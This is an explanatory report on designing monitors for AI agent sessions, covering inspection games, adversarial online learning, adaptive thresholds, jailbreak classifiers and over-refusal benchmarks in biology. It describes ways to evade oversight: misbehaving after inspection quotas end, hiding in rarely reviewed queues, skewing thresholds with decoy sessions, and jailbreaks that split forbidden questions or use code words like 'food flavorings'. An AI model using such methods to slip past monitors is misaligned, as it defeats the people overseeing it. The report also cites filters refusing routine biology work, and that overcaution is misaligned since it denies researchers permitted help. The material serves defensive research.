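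Inspecting 10% of the company's million daily sessions would mean reading 100,000 transcripts a day, but its reviewers can read only 1,000, or 0.1%. Inspection at that rate deters only someone who would lose more than 999 times what they hope to gain if caught. The company does better by inspecting where the stakes are high. If only 5,000 sessions a day open a customer database, 1,000 inspections cover 20% of them. Violations that take many sessions are also easier to deter. If a theft pays off only after 106 sessions, and catching any one of them stops it, inspecting 0.1% of sessions gives a 10% chance of reading at least one.

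Different violations require different inspection rates. If copying a database brings a gain of 3 and the loss if caught is still 9, the required rate rises to 25%. Das and colleagues, who study false claims for benefits and loans, set the inspection rates so that no false claim is much more attractive than another. They also assume that people who are indifferent between honesty and cheating will do whatever is worse for the inspector, so the company's rate should be slightly above 10%, not exactly 10%.

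### Sticking to the plan

Suppose an inspection costs the inspector k and catching a violation earns r. An inspector who decides each day whether to inspect will do so only if violations are common enough. In the standard equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, people violate at a rate of k/r. With k = 1 and r = 20, that is 5%. The penalty, d, doesn't affect this rate. Raising d from 9 to 19 lets inspectors halve their inspection rate from 10% to 5%, so violations stay at 5%.

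Ishikawa and Fontanari found that this paradox can disappear in small simulated populations where people copy those who do better. Penalties tended to eliminate crime when they were either very high or barely above the gain from crime, and worked worst in between. When citizens vastly outnumbered inspectors, however, penalties stopped mattering. If crime started out rarer than k/r, inspectors lost more than they gained by inspecting, on average, and every citizen eventually became a criminal. The model is very simple, but it illustrates the danger of cutting inspections because they find little.

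An inspector can avoid this problem by committing to a rate in advance, which Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir call leadership in *Inspection games* (2002). Once the company in the worked example has committed to reading 11% of the relevant sessions, the violator does better by behaving, and the company keeps reading even when it finds nothing. Das and colleagues prove that when the inspector commits first, higher penalties and cheaper inspections can only help. They also find that, under their assumptions, adjusting the rates after seeing the claims offers no advantage.

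A monitor built for an adversary must keep the adversary from knowing when inspections are over. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) studies an inspector with a fixed number of visits, which the other side can count. If the inspector commits to a strategy in advance, the other side obeys the law for as long as inspections remain. A company that reads its first 1,000 sessions each morning and then stops would give an adversary a chance to misbehave unobserved in the afternoon.

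### When inspection doesn't deter

As d approaches zero, the required rate approaches 100%. Someone using a stolen credit card and a throwaway account loses almost nothing when the company closes the account. Penalties also do little to deter someone who doesn't expect to be around for the punishment, or whose possible gain is far larger than any penalty the company can impose. The formula doesn't help with accidents either, because an agent that empties the wrong folder isn't weighing gains against losses. An agent that misbehaves on purpose may not care about any penalty. Inspection can still find such cases and limit the damage, but the company has to rely on catching them rather than deterring them.

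Harsher penalties also have drawbacks. *Audit Games* (2013) models punishment as harming the defender too, for example by creating a fearful environment. *Inspector Leadership*, a chapter on arms-control-style inspections, notes that most inspected parties obey the rules and that both sides want to avoid false alarms. If the company bans customers after a single inspection, it could lose an honest customer every time a reviewer makes a mistake.

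### Testing by trying to break it

Testing a monitor on old attacks shows how well it handles attempts to get past an earlier monitor, or no monitor at all. A red team, the people a company pays to get past its current monitor, needs to know that monitor's design. The team should also be free to adapt its attacks to the monitor because, according to NIST, researchers have repeatedly published defences tested against weak attackers, and stronger attacks then broke the defences. The AI Security Institute also recommends having outsiders gather or assess some of the evidence, to guard against a developer going easy on its own work.

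A single success by the red team proves that the monitor has a gap, but a month without one proves much less, because other testers, or the same ones with another week, might have found a way in. Recording how much effort each success took is more informative. In later work, the AI Security Institute uses red-team results to model how far safeguards deter real misuse. The reasoning resembles that of Dalvi's spammer, who gives up when a disguise takes more than 20 points. If a skilled tester needs 40 hours to get past the company's monitor, a thief who expects to make $500 will probably look elsewhere. But if one thief gets through and shares the method, the next may need only five minutes, so the company should also measure how easily others can reuse an attack.

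Singh (2026) proves in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that a one-off certificate can't bound an adaptive adversary's later conduct, but that continued monitoring with the power to revoke the certificate can limit the excess harm. The company therefore needs to keep reviewing live sessions after an agent passes its tests, and to give someone the authority to switch it off.

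## Must a guarantee against every sequence hurt performance on ordinary data?

When nobody is trying to evade it, the file-log monitor misses 20 extra harmful sessions a day, which is the performance it gives up on ordinary data in return for a worst-case guarantee. That figure assumes that the company picks one monitor and sticks with it. A monitor that learns from each session might do well on ordinary data and still cope with an adversary. Online learning theorists have worked out when this is possible, and it depends heavily on the task. For some tasks, a guarantee against every sequence requires giving up almost no performance on ordinary data, while for others no useful guarantee exists.

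### Learning a cut-off

Suppose every session has a suspicion score between 0 and 1, and a session is harmful exactly when its score is at or above a cut-off that the company doesn't know. The monitor classifies each session as it arrives and then learns whether it was harmful. Theorists usually judge a learner by its regret, which is the number of mistakes it makes beyond those of the best fixed choice in hindsight. Here that choice is the right cut-off, which would have made no mistakes, so the monitor's regret is its total number of mistakes.

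If the scores are drawn at random from one fixed distribution, a simple monitor does well. It lets a session pass if some session already known to be harmless scored at least as high, and flags everything else. It never misses a harmful session, and it raises a false flag only when a harmless session scores higher than all the harmless ones before it. The kth harmless session does so with probability 1/k, so the expected number of mistakes over the first k harmless sessions is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k, or roughly ln k + 0.58. Over a million sessions, nearly all of them harmless, that comes to about 14.

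An adversary can make the same problem hopeless. The standard attack, which Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2020) describe in *Smoothed Analysis of Online and Differentially Private Learning*, always picks a score in the middle of the range where the cut-off could still be. The first session scores 0.5. If the monitor flags it, the session turns out to be harmless, so the cut-off must be higher, and the next session scores 0.75. If the monitor lets that one pass, it turns out to be harmful, and the next scores 0.625. The range keeps halving but never disappears. A monitor that follows fixed rules will be wrong about all million sessions, even though some cut-off would have been right about every one. Guessing at random helps a little, but if the adversary tosses a coin to decide whether each session is harmful, any monitor is wrong half the time on average.

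An opponent who knows the real cut-off and the monitor's current one can make the monitor err by choosing a score between the two. This does as much damage as deciding the truth after seeing the monitor's answer, so letting the adversary decide late is less unfair than it may seem.

### Why random data are so much easier

*Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* (Blanchard and Kpotufe, 2025) defines two measures of complexity that explain the gap. One is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of cases that a set of rules can label in every possible way. For cut-offs it is 1. A session that scores 0.5 is harmful if the cut-off is 0.4 and harmless if it is 0.6, but with two sessions, at 0.3 and 0.6, no cut-off makes the lower one harmful and the higher one harmless. A learner can succeed on random data, meaning that its average regret per case shrinks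 towards zero, whenever the VC dimension is finite.

The Littlestone dimension is the length of the longest series of questions for which every possible run of answers fits one of the rules, where each question can depend on the earlier answers. The halving attack is such a series and can go on forever, so the Littlestone dimension of cut-offs is infinite. A learner can succeed against an unrestricted adversary only if this dimension is finite.

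Blanchard and Kpotufe call the sets of rules that pass this test "somewhat contrived". One of their examples is the set of rules that pick out at most k items, which has a Littlestone dimension of k. A blocklist with room for k entries is a rule of this kind. If the company adds an item to the list after each miss, it will make at most k mistakes, no matter who chooses the order. Most monitors are closer to the cut-off problem, though, because any classifier that adds up evidence and compares the total with a threshold contains that problem.

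Rounding the scores to 1,000 possible values limits the adversary to forcing nine mistakes on a monitor that always guesses the middle of the remaining range. However, some harmful sessions will then share a score with harmless ones, and no cut-off gets both right. Those errors don't count as regret because the best cut-off makes them too, but the company still suffers the harm.

### Choosing among options

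Many oversight decisions are choices from a short list. Suppose reviewers take each session from one of two queues, one for suspicious wording and one for suspicious file logs. They learn whether the session they read was harmful, but not what they would have found in the other queue. Theorists call this a bandit problem. Regret is the number of harmful sessions the reviewers would have found by always using the better queue, minus the number they did find.

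*The best of both worlds* (Bubeck and Slivkins, 2012) compares the standard algorithms for the two kinds of data. UCB1, designed for random data, has regret that grows like ln n over n rounds, while Exp3, designed for any sequence, has regret that grows like √n. Over 1,000,000 reviews, or nearly three years at 1,000 a day, ln n is 14 and √n is 1,000, ignoring constants. Even 1,000 lost finds are only one per thousand reviews. The adversary can do far less damage here than with the cut-off, because the learner only has to match the better of two fixed choices.

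Each algorithm does worse on the kind of data the other was designed for. UCB1 picks whichever queue could plausibly have the highest hit rate, so it soon stops checking the one that seems worse. An adversary can then move all the harmful sessions there, and regret grows in proportion to n. Exp3 keeps checking both queues, so in its original form its regret is about √n even when the data are random.

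Bubeck and Slivkins designed one algorithm, SAO, to have nearly the best regret in both cases. It starts by treating the data as random. With two queues, it first explores, picking each with probability ½ until one has a clearly higher estimated hit rate. It then concentrates on that queue but still picks the other for review t with probability τ/(2t), where τ is the number of reviews that exploration took. That probability is 5% when t is ten times τ and 0.5% when t is a hundred times τ.

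After every review, SAO checks whether the data still look random. It checks that the leading queue is still ahead by about the same margin as before. It also estimates each hit rate twice, first as a plain average of the results and then with extra weight on results from reviews that were unlikely to happen. The two estimates should agree on random data, but they can differ if a queue's quality changes over time. If any check fails, SAO switches permanently to a version of Exp3.

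It is hard to check the weaker queue often enough to notice a change without wasting many reviews on it. SAO manages this, but its bounds are looser than those of the specialised algorithms. Its bound is √n multiplied by (ln n)^1.5 against an adversary and grows like (ln n)² on random data. At a million reviews, these are about 51,000 and 190 before constants, compared with 1,000 and 14 for the specialised algorithms. Bubeck and Slivkins describe SAO as a theoretical proof of concept.

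### What low regret on random data gives away

Auer and Chiang (2016), in *An algorithm with nearly optimal pseudo-regret for both stochastic and adversarial bandits*, proved that part of this loss in performance is unavoidable. If a learner's regret over n rounds of random data grows more slowly than (ln n)², an adaptive adversary can make its expected regret far larger than √n.

Their proof applies to the two queues. Suppose half the sessions in the wording queue are harmful, and three in eight in the file-log queue. Suppose also that the reviews are divided into phases, each three times as long as the one before. A learner with very low regret can make only a few reviews of the file-log queue, so in at least one phase it hardly reviews that queue. From the start of that phase, the adversary raises the file-log queue's hit rate to five in eight. The learner has a small but real chance of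 missing the change for the whole phase. Because the phase is longer than all the earlier ones put together, the loss outweighs anything the learner gained before. If the learner starts reviewing the file-log queue more often, an adaptive adversary lowers the hit rate again, so the learner gains nothing by noticing the change.

This gives the company another reason to keep inspections that find little, because an opponent can hide in a queue that reviewers rarely check.

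The result applies to strict regret, which compares the learner with the option that turned out best in that particular run. Pseudo-regret is more lenient and compares the learner with the option that is best on average over all possible runs. The two can differ a lot when an adversary reacts to the learner's random choices, because the best option may then vary from run to run. Auer and Chiang's SAPO algorithm achieves nearly optimal pseudo-regret on both random and adversarial data. Like SAO, it switches when its tests suggest that the data aren't random. Because each test is unreliable, SAPO switches only after a number of positive results proportional to ln n, which reduces the chance of a false alarm to about 1 in n.

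### One rule for both kinds of data

Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, closed the remaining gap for pseudo-regret without any tests or switching. At each round t, their algorithm picks option i with probability

wᵢ = 4/[η(Lᵢ − x)]²,

where Lᵢ is the estimated total loss from option i so far, η is 2/√t, and x is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. An option's share falls with the square of how far behind it is, so a poor option fades but never disappears.

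A rough calculation shows why this works on random data. If one queue is worse by Δ per review, it will be about Δt behind after t reviews. Its share is then about 4/(2Δ√t)², or 1/(Δ²t). Over T reviews, this adds up to about (ln T)/Δ² reviews of the worse queue. Each adds Δ to the loss, so the total loss is about (ln T)/Δ, which is the best possible rate.

With two queues and a million reviews, Zimmert and Seldin's bounds limit pseudo-regret to 5,658 finds against any adversary, and to about 750 if the data are random and the hit rates differ by ten percentage points. A refined version comes within a factor of 2 of the lowest possible regret on random data, in the long run and for hit rates near one half. In simulations with random data, it did only slightly worse than Thompson Sampling, a popular method for such data, and much better than UCB1.

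Another experiment in the paper is more relevant to drift. The best option and its lead stayed the same throughout, but the losses of all the options rose and fell together on a fixed timetable, regardless of what the learner did. For the company, this would be like harmful sessions becoming much more common in both queues at once and later much rarer. UCB1 and Thompson Sampling both had regret that grew almost in proportion to the number of rounds, while Tsallis-INF was almost unaffected. So a guarantee against adversaries can also protect against ordinary drift, and a method that does very well on i.i.d. data can fail even without an opponent.

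Theorists used to design a new algorithm for each variety of bandit problem. *A Blackbox Approach to Best of Both Worlds in Bandits and Beyond* (Dann, Wei and Zimmert, 2023) gives a general way to convert a wide family of worst-case algorithms into ones that also do well on random data. The converted algorithm starts with one option as the favourite. If it chooses a different option more than half the time in the current period, and that period is at least twice as long as the previous one, it starts again with that option as the favourite. The method covers problems where the learner sees some information before each choice, as a monitor does when it can read a session's details.

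These algorithms also handle the likely case of mostly ordinary data with a few attackers. In Dann and colleagues' analysis, the extra regret grows only like √C, where C is the total amount by which an adversary distorts otherwise random losses. The adversary therefore has to distort the losses four times as much to double the extra regret.

### When the price is real

If the company has to make one final decision, however, no learner can always match the best error rates for random data while keeping the best guarantee against an adversary. Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Best of both worlds*. They give the example of a law enforcement agency that watches one target a week and picks one to investigate thoroughly at the end of the year.

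On random data, the agency should soon stop watching targets that look innocent and concentrate on the close contenders. A target who knows this can behave well until the agency stops watching. Against the worst sequence, no strategy beats picking a target uniformly at random every week by more than a constant factor.

Uniform watching can need many more observations than the best methods for random data. Suppose there are K targets, and Δ₍ₖ₎ is the gap between the worst offender and the kth worst (for k = 1, it is the gap to the runner-up). The number of observations needed is roughly proportional to K/Δ₍₁₎² for uniform watching and to the largest value of k/Δ₍ₖ₎² for the best methods on random data. With 100 targets, a runner-up 0.1 behind and everyone else 0.5 behind, these come to 10,000 and 400, so uniform watching would take about 25 times as long. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues designed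 a robust learner that often does better than uniform watching on random data, but on some problems even the best robust learner does worse than methods specialised for random data. A company that reads a few sessions from each customer before choosing one for a full audit faces the same tradeoff.

### Adversaries with imperfect aim

The halving attack needs unlimited precision. After 30 rounds, the adversary has to hit a range about a billionth wide. Theorists therefore study smoothed adversaries, who choose the distribution each case is drawn from but not the exact case. An adversary is σ-smooth if the chance of landing in any region is at most 1/σ times what it would be for a uniformly random choice. At σ = 1 every case is uniformly random, and as σ approaches zero the adversary becomes unrestricted. With σ = 0.01, the most precise attack possible is a random score from a band 0.01 wide.

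That small amount of randomness is enough to limit the monitor's mistakes. Suppose the monitor always places its cut-off in the middle of the uncertain range, so that each mistake at least halves the range. After 27 mistakes, the range is less than a hundred-millionth wide, and the adversary's chance of hitting it is less than one in a million per session. Over a million sessions, the monitor makes fewer than 28 mistakes on average. Greater precision helps the adversary only a little. If σ is one in a billion, the same calculation gives about 51 mistakes. Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2018), in *Online Learning*, made the same point about linear classifiers, which become learnable with even exponentially small noise.

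The result extends well beyond cut-offs. In *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (2021), Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty prove that regret against an adaptive σ-smooth adversary grows roughly like √(Td ln(1/σ)), where T is the number of cases and d is the VC dimension. This bound does not depend on the Littlestone dimension. For σ of one in a billion, it is only about four and a half times √(Td), the rate without an adaptive adversary. The proof compares the adversary's cases with a much larger random sample of about T/σ cases, which almost certainly includes every case the adversary produced. So if few cases in the sample fall in a troublesome region, few of the adversary's cases can fall there.

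Whether a real opponent is smoothed depends on what they can control and see. Opponents can't aim for a precise score if their requests pass through a noisy process or if they never see the monitor's scores. But an attacker who has a copy of the monitor and can change a request one letter at a time may be able to hit almost any score exactly.

Smoothing doesn't always help. Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2024), in *Smoothed Online Classification can be Harder than Batch Classification*, built a set of rules that a learner can learn from a random sample but not online, even when every case is uniformly random and the adversary controls only the labels. Their construction needs an unlimited number of possible labels. Smoothing works as well as before when the number is fixed and finite, so the result doesn't apply to a monitor that only decides between harmful and harmless.

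The kind of randomness also matters. Blanchard and Kpotufe studied adversaries under many constraints. They found that, for rules with a finite VC dimension, learning against an oblivious adversary is possible only if the adversary can't keep finding regions where the remaining rules disagree and aiming a substantial share of cases there indefinitely. Suppose an attacker's sessions are random half the time and exactly as planned the other half. The attacker can still use the planned half for the halving attack. Blanchard and Kpotufe also give examples where a learner can succeed against an oblivious adversary but not an adaptive one. For linear classifiers, learning is possible against both kinds of adversary under the same conditions, and one algorithm works in all of those cases without knowing the adversary's constraints.

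### A threshold that corrects itself

A company may care less about regret than about keeping an error rate near a target. Conformal prediction is a family of methods for doing this. In its usual form, a model gives a set of possible answers, and the method adjusts the size of the set so that it contains the right answer, say, 90% of the time. The online version adjusts the size after every case. *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) proves guarantees for this version on both arbitrary and i.i.d. data.

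The company could use the same rule to hold its false positive rate at a target α. Take only the harmless sessions, and let qₜ be the threshold when the tth one arrives. The update is

qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + ηₜ(eₜ − α),

where eₜ is 1 if the monitor flagged the session and 0 if it didn't, and ηₜ is the step size. With α = 0.1% and a step size of 0.01, each false flag raises the threshold by 0.00999, and each harmless session that passes lowers it by 0.00001.

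This works for any sequence because the threshold can't run away. Suppose all scores lie between 0 and B. If there are too many false flags, the threshold climbs until it exceeds B, and then no session can trigger another. If there are too few, it sinks until false flags start again. With a fixed step size η, the threshold always stays within a range of width B + η, so the number of false flags can never differ from αT by more than (B + η)/η. When the steps shrink over time, the general result is

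|false positive rate − α| ≤ (B + η₁)/(η_T · T).

With B = 1 and ηₜ = 1/√t, the bound after 10,000 harmless sessions is 2/(0.01 × 10,000) = 0.02, or 2 percentage points. For a target of 0.1%, this guarantees only that the false positive rate is at most 2.1%. After four million harmless sessions, or about four days of the company's traffic, the bound shrinks to 0.1 percentage points.

On i.i.d. data, the company would also like the threshold to settle at the right value, which depends on the step sizes. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that with a fixed step the threshold never settles. It will infinitely often be so low that it flags everything, and infinitely often so high that it flags nothing, even though the long-run average is correct. If the steps shrink like 1/t^(½+ε), for some ε between 0 and ½, the threshold converges to the right value, provided that value is unique. Steps of 1/√t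 shrink slightly too slowly to meet this condition. Moving to ε = 0.1 raises the worst-case bound at 10,000 sessions from 0.02 to about 0.05, so improving behaviour on ordinary data somewhat weakens the guarantee.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested both kinds of step on electricity demand in Australia and on a large collection of images. Both met the 90% target equally well over the whole run, but the fixed step produced much larger swings from one moment to the next because it overcorrected after a few errors in a row. Small steps, however, respond slowly when conditions change. The bound allows the step size to increase occasionally, so the company could reset it to a larger value whenever a CUSUM alarm goes off.

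### What an average can hide

A monitor could ignore the content of the sessions, flag every thousandth one, and have a false positive rate of 0.1% on any sequence of harmless sessions. The guarantee covers only the number of errors, not when they happen, and how useful the flags are depends entirely on the scores. If the company used the same method to hold its miss rate at 10%, the monitor could catch 9,000 harmless-looking probes that count as attempted thefts and miss the 1,000 sessions in which someone copied a database. Regret has the same weakness. A learner can have zero regret on a day when both queues missed the worst attack, because neither fixed choice would have found it.

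An adversary can also exploit the correction. Suppose the step size is 0.01 and the target false positive rate is 0.1%. Ten harmless sessions designed to look suspicious would raise the threshold by about 0.1, and it would take about 10,000 ordinary sessions, or a quarter of an hour of traffic, to bring it back down. During that time, a harmful session that would normally trigger a flag could pass, even though the false positive rate would stay on target throughout.

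The rule also needs the true label of every case it counts. This is manageable for false positives, because at a rate of 0.1% reviewers can read all of the roughly 1,000 flags a day, and if they assume every unflagged session is harmless, they will be wrong about at most 100 in a million. Controlling misses is much harder, because the labels would have to come from random audits. At one harmful session every ten days, collecting the 10,000 labelled cases needed for even the 0.02 bound would take more than 270 years.

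## What does robustness cost in false alarms and lost usefulness?

Suppose the company builds a monitor that catches 95 of the 100 harmful sessions each day, even when the people behind them try to evade it. With a false positive rate of 0.38%, the monitor also flags about 3,800 of the 999,900 harmless sessions, so only 2.4% of its flags are correct. With a rate of 0.05%, it flags about 500 of them, and 16% of its flags are correct. Both false positive rates come from systems that Anthropic built to protect its Claude models from jailbreaks.

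### Why most alarms are false

The share of flags that are correct is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f),

where π is the base rate, d is the share of harmful sessions that the monitor catches and f is the false positive rate. When π is 0.01%, f matters much more than d. Catching all 100 harmful sessions instead of 95 would raise the share of correct flags only from 2.4% to 2.6%. For half the flags to be correct, the monitor could wrongly flag no more than one harmless session in about 10,500.

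In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson made this argument about software that searches computer logs for break-ins. The paper's example is a small network that produces a million log entries a day and suffers two break-ins, each affecting ten entries. Even if the software caught every break-in, a false alarm rate of 0.1% would mean that only about 2% of alarms were correct. Raising that share to two-thirds would require a false alarm rate of 0.001%.

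Axelsson was mainly worried about how people would respond to false alarms. Research in power stations and paper mills suggested that most operators lose all faith in a device by the time half its alarms are false, though nobody had run such experiments in computer security. Attackers can exploit this distrust. Axelsson mentions old advice to try getting past a building's electronic alarm during normal working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

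At five minutes per flag, 3,895 flags a day would take about 40 full-time reviewers. The company's team can read only 1,000, and if it picked flags at random, it would find about 24 of the 95 harmful sessions. Reading the highest scores first would help, but not against an attacker who has learned to score just above the threshold. With a false positive rate of 0.05%, the team could read all 595 flags and still have time for 405 random audits.

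If the monitor blocks sessions automatically, false alarms burden users instead. At a false-alarm rate of 0.38%, the company wrongly blocks 40 sessions for every harmful one it stops, and at 0.05% it wrongly blocks about five. Forty may be too many if the harm is an insulting email, but few people would object if it is a chemical weapon.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a defence against universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that get past a model's safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a subject. The paper's threat model is a person without scientific training who wants to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They would need detailed, reliable answers to many questions, so a trick that works once is much less useful to them than a universal jailbreak.

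The researchers started with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules that allowed explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but prohibited helping someone purify restricted chemicals. A model trained to be helpful but not to refuse then wrote questions on each topic, along with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers translated and paraphrased this material, rewrote some of it in the style of known jailbreaks, and had a model generate new attacks.

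They used the results and a large pool of harmless queries to train two classifiers. The input classifier checks the user's prompt. The output classifier updates its score with each token (a word or part of a word) the model produces, and cuts off the answer as soon as the score passes a threshold.

About 183 active testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking an early prototype, with rewards of up to $15,000, and none found a universal jailbreak. But the prototype would have refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. At that rate, the company would refuse 440,000 sessions a day, or more than 4,600 for each harmful session stopped.

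For the next version, Sharma and colleagues greatly expanded the list of permitted topics and recalibrated the thresholds to block as many jailbreaks as possible while keeping false positives below fixed limits. On one collection of real conversations, for example, the refusal rate could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points. This combines the two approaches to oversight, since the classifiers learn from deliberate attacks but must stay within limits on refusals measured on ordinary traffic.

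Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports results for classifiers that guard against chemical weapons. They cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the refusal rate in a sample of real conversations by 0.38 percentage points and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

Some of the reduction in refusals may have come from making the system less robust. In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a system of this kind for a week, and one team found a universal jailbreak. The most serious participants spent a total of about 3,700 hours on the attack, not much more than the prototype's testers had. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the questions were different and participants quickly learned from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, which someone trying to make a weapon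 would have to find out in a laboratory.

### Reading both sides of a conversation

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) began by looking for weaknesses in the older design. In one kind of attack, the user splits a forbidden question into harmless-looking pieces, such as functions scattered through a computer program, and asks the model to put them together. In another, the user tells the model to disguise its answer, for instance by calling chemicals "food flavorings", so that the answer looks like a recipe to the output classifier.

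These attacks make the model less capable by varying amounts. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally, 49% under one attack and 32% under another. An attacker therefore gives something up for the disguise, as Dalvi's spammer did, and has a reason to look for one that reduces capability less.

The researchers replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the question. The code term "food flavorings" looks much more suspicious when read alongside the instruction that introduced it. Testers found serious vulnerabilities less than half as often per query, but the new classifier used 50% more compute than the older pair.

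To reduce compute, the researchers added a less compute-intensive classifier that screens all traffic and passes about 10% of it to the more intensive one. Many false alarms are acceptable at this first stage because the first classifier doesn't refuse anything. If it wrongly flagged 100,000 of the company's sessions, the second classifier could clear nearly all of them without the users noticing. Together with newer models and other optimisations, this cut compute to less than a fifth of what the exchange classifier needed on its own.

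The final system uses a linear probe as its first stage. As a model writes, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

p = σ(w·a + c),

where a is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, c is a constant, and σ converts the total into a probability of harm. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no cost.

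Two changes in training made the probe more accurate. First, the researchers averaged its scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word wouldn't set off a false alarm. Second, they gave a lot of weight to points in a conversation where the probe gives a high harm score, and little to points where the score is low. Many harmful conversations begin innocently, and ordinary training would push the probe to give a high score to any opening that sometimes leads to harm. The new weighting lets the probe give innocent openings a low score, while still heavily penalizing high scores on harmless conversations.

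In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to an exchange classifier. The decision then depends on a weighted average of their scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe. This works better than using either alone because their mistakes overlap less than those of two ordinary classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues compare the four systems as follows:

| System | Compute added, relative to the older design | Serious vulnerabilities found | Serious vulnerabilities per million test queries | Refusal rate on real traffic |
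|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, with separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

A vulnerability counts as serious if it lets someone get useful answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the final system would add about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

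### Better designs can improve both

Moving a classifier's threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other, but the exchange classifier had about half the refusal rate of the older design and also seemed harder to break. It improved on both because it had more information, which made disguised requests easier to distinguish from ordinary ones. The final system used an eighth of the cascade's compute but refused more traffic, which would mean about 140 more refusals a day for the company.

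Image recognition has a similar history. In adversarial training, developers train a network on pictures they have altered slightly, in whatever way confuses it most. When Madry and colleagues tried this in 2017 on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, their network correctly classified about 87% of ordinary pictures, compared with 95% for a normally trained network, and less than 50% of altered ones. Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2018 that robustness might be fundamentally at odds with accuracy. By 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues had reached about 94% on ordinary pictures and 74% on altered ones, using much more data and compute. On that test, most of the loss in ordinary accuracy has disappeared, though the networks are still far from fully robust.

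### Which refusal rate to believe

Anthropic has published several refusal rates for the older Constitutional Classifiers. The 0.38-point increase comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals, and Anthropic notes that it wasn't statistically significant. Sharma and colleagues also report a rate of 1.74% for improved classifiers that cover biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as chemical ones. The 0.073% in the table is the rate for a later implementation in its first week on live traffic. Cunningham and colleagues had set its thresholds to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chats.

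The apparent progress depends heavily on the baseline. Anthropic announced an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% with the original system to 0.05% with the new one. Measured from 0.073%, the drop is about a third. For the company, refusals would fall from 730 a day to 500, rather than from 3,800 to 500.

The 0.05% figure is the share of all queries that the system flagged in a month-long trial, including any that were really harmful, so it isn't exactly a false positive rate. It is also a rate per query, and an agent may send its model many queries in a session. If errors were independent, a session of 100 queries would have nearly a 5% chance of at least one false flag. But errors probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so most sessions would have none and a few would have many.

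### How much the attacks prove

Testers found only one serious vulnerability in the final system in 198,000 queries, which is encouraging, but the numbers are small. If the system were as easy to break as the older design, testers would still have found at most one about 12% of the time. If it were as easy to break as the two-stage cascade, they would have found at most one about half the time. There is better evidence that the newer designs as a group are harder to break than the older one. Testers found eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries to the newer designs, compared with 13 in 695,000 to the older one.

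The systems also protected different Claude models, and the researchers changed the rewards and half the forbidden questions partway through. Paid testers found no jailbreak that got fully detailed answers to every question from the two-stage cascade. Experts outside the paid programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and a lot of effort, which suggests that a more determined opponent could do better than the table implies.

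All these tests concern weapons that could kill large numbers of people. The results don't show how well the same methods would work against an agent that leaks a customer's data, where harmful and harmless actions may look much more alike. They also don't show that a monitor would catch 95% of real misuse. The 95% in the company's example matches the share of synthetic jailbreaks that the 2025 classifiers blocked, and real attackers may use jailbreaks that are harder to block.

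### Refusals in biology

The refusal rate can be low on average but high for people whose work resembles what the classifiers are designed to detect. Suppose 1% of the company's sessions involve biology and all 500 daily false refusals occur in those sessions. Biologists would then lose 5% of their sessions. Sharma and colleagues found that extra refusals were more noticeable for chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did.

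*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of models and agent software on 61 routine tasks from published biology and 46 fictional tasks with a concealed hazard. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones. One routine task is a request for molecules that bind to cobra toxin, as an antivenom would. One hazardous task is a request for help producing an unnamed protein that can be identified as a toxin only by examining the attached file.

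Most of the refusals came from filters that block a request before the model starts work. With GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, while the model itself declined only 4%. The combinations that refused more hazardous tasks also refused more routine ones, with a correlation of 0.91, so strictness alone didn't make them better at telling the two apart. The benchmark is deliberately difficult, because its routine tasks are full of alarming words and its hazardous tasks are worded to avoid them. The figures therefore don't show how often biologists are refused in their ordinary work.

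*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) controlled for wording by using sets of three protein-design requests that kept the task the same but changed the target from a harmless human protein to one from a dangerous germ, and then to a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated organism. Across 19 models, refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. The paper measured how well each model distinguished the levels of risk with Youden's J, the share of risky requests refused minus the share of harmless ones refused. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, but only the seventh-highest refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7's Youden's J was 65% lower than that of earlier versions, and it was no better at detecting risky requests.

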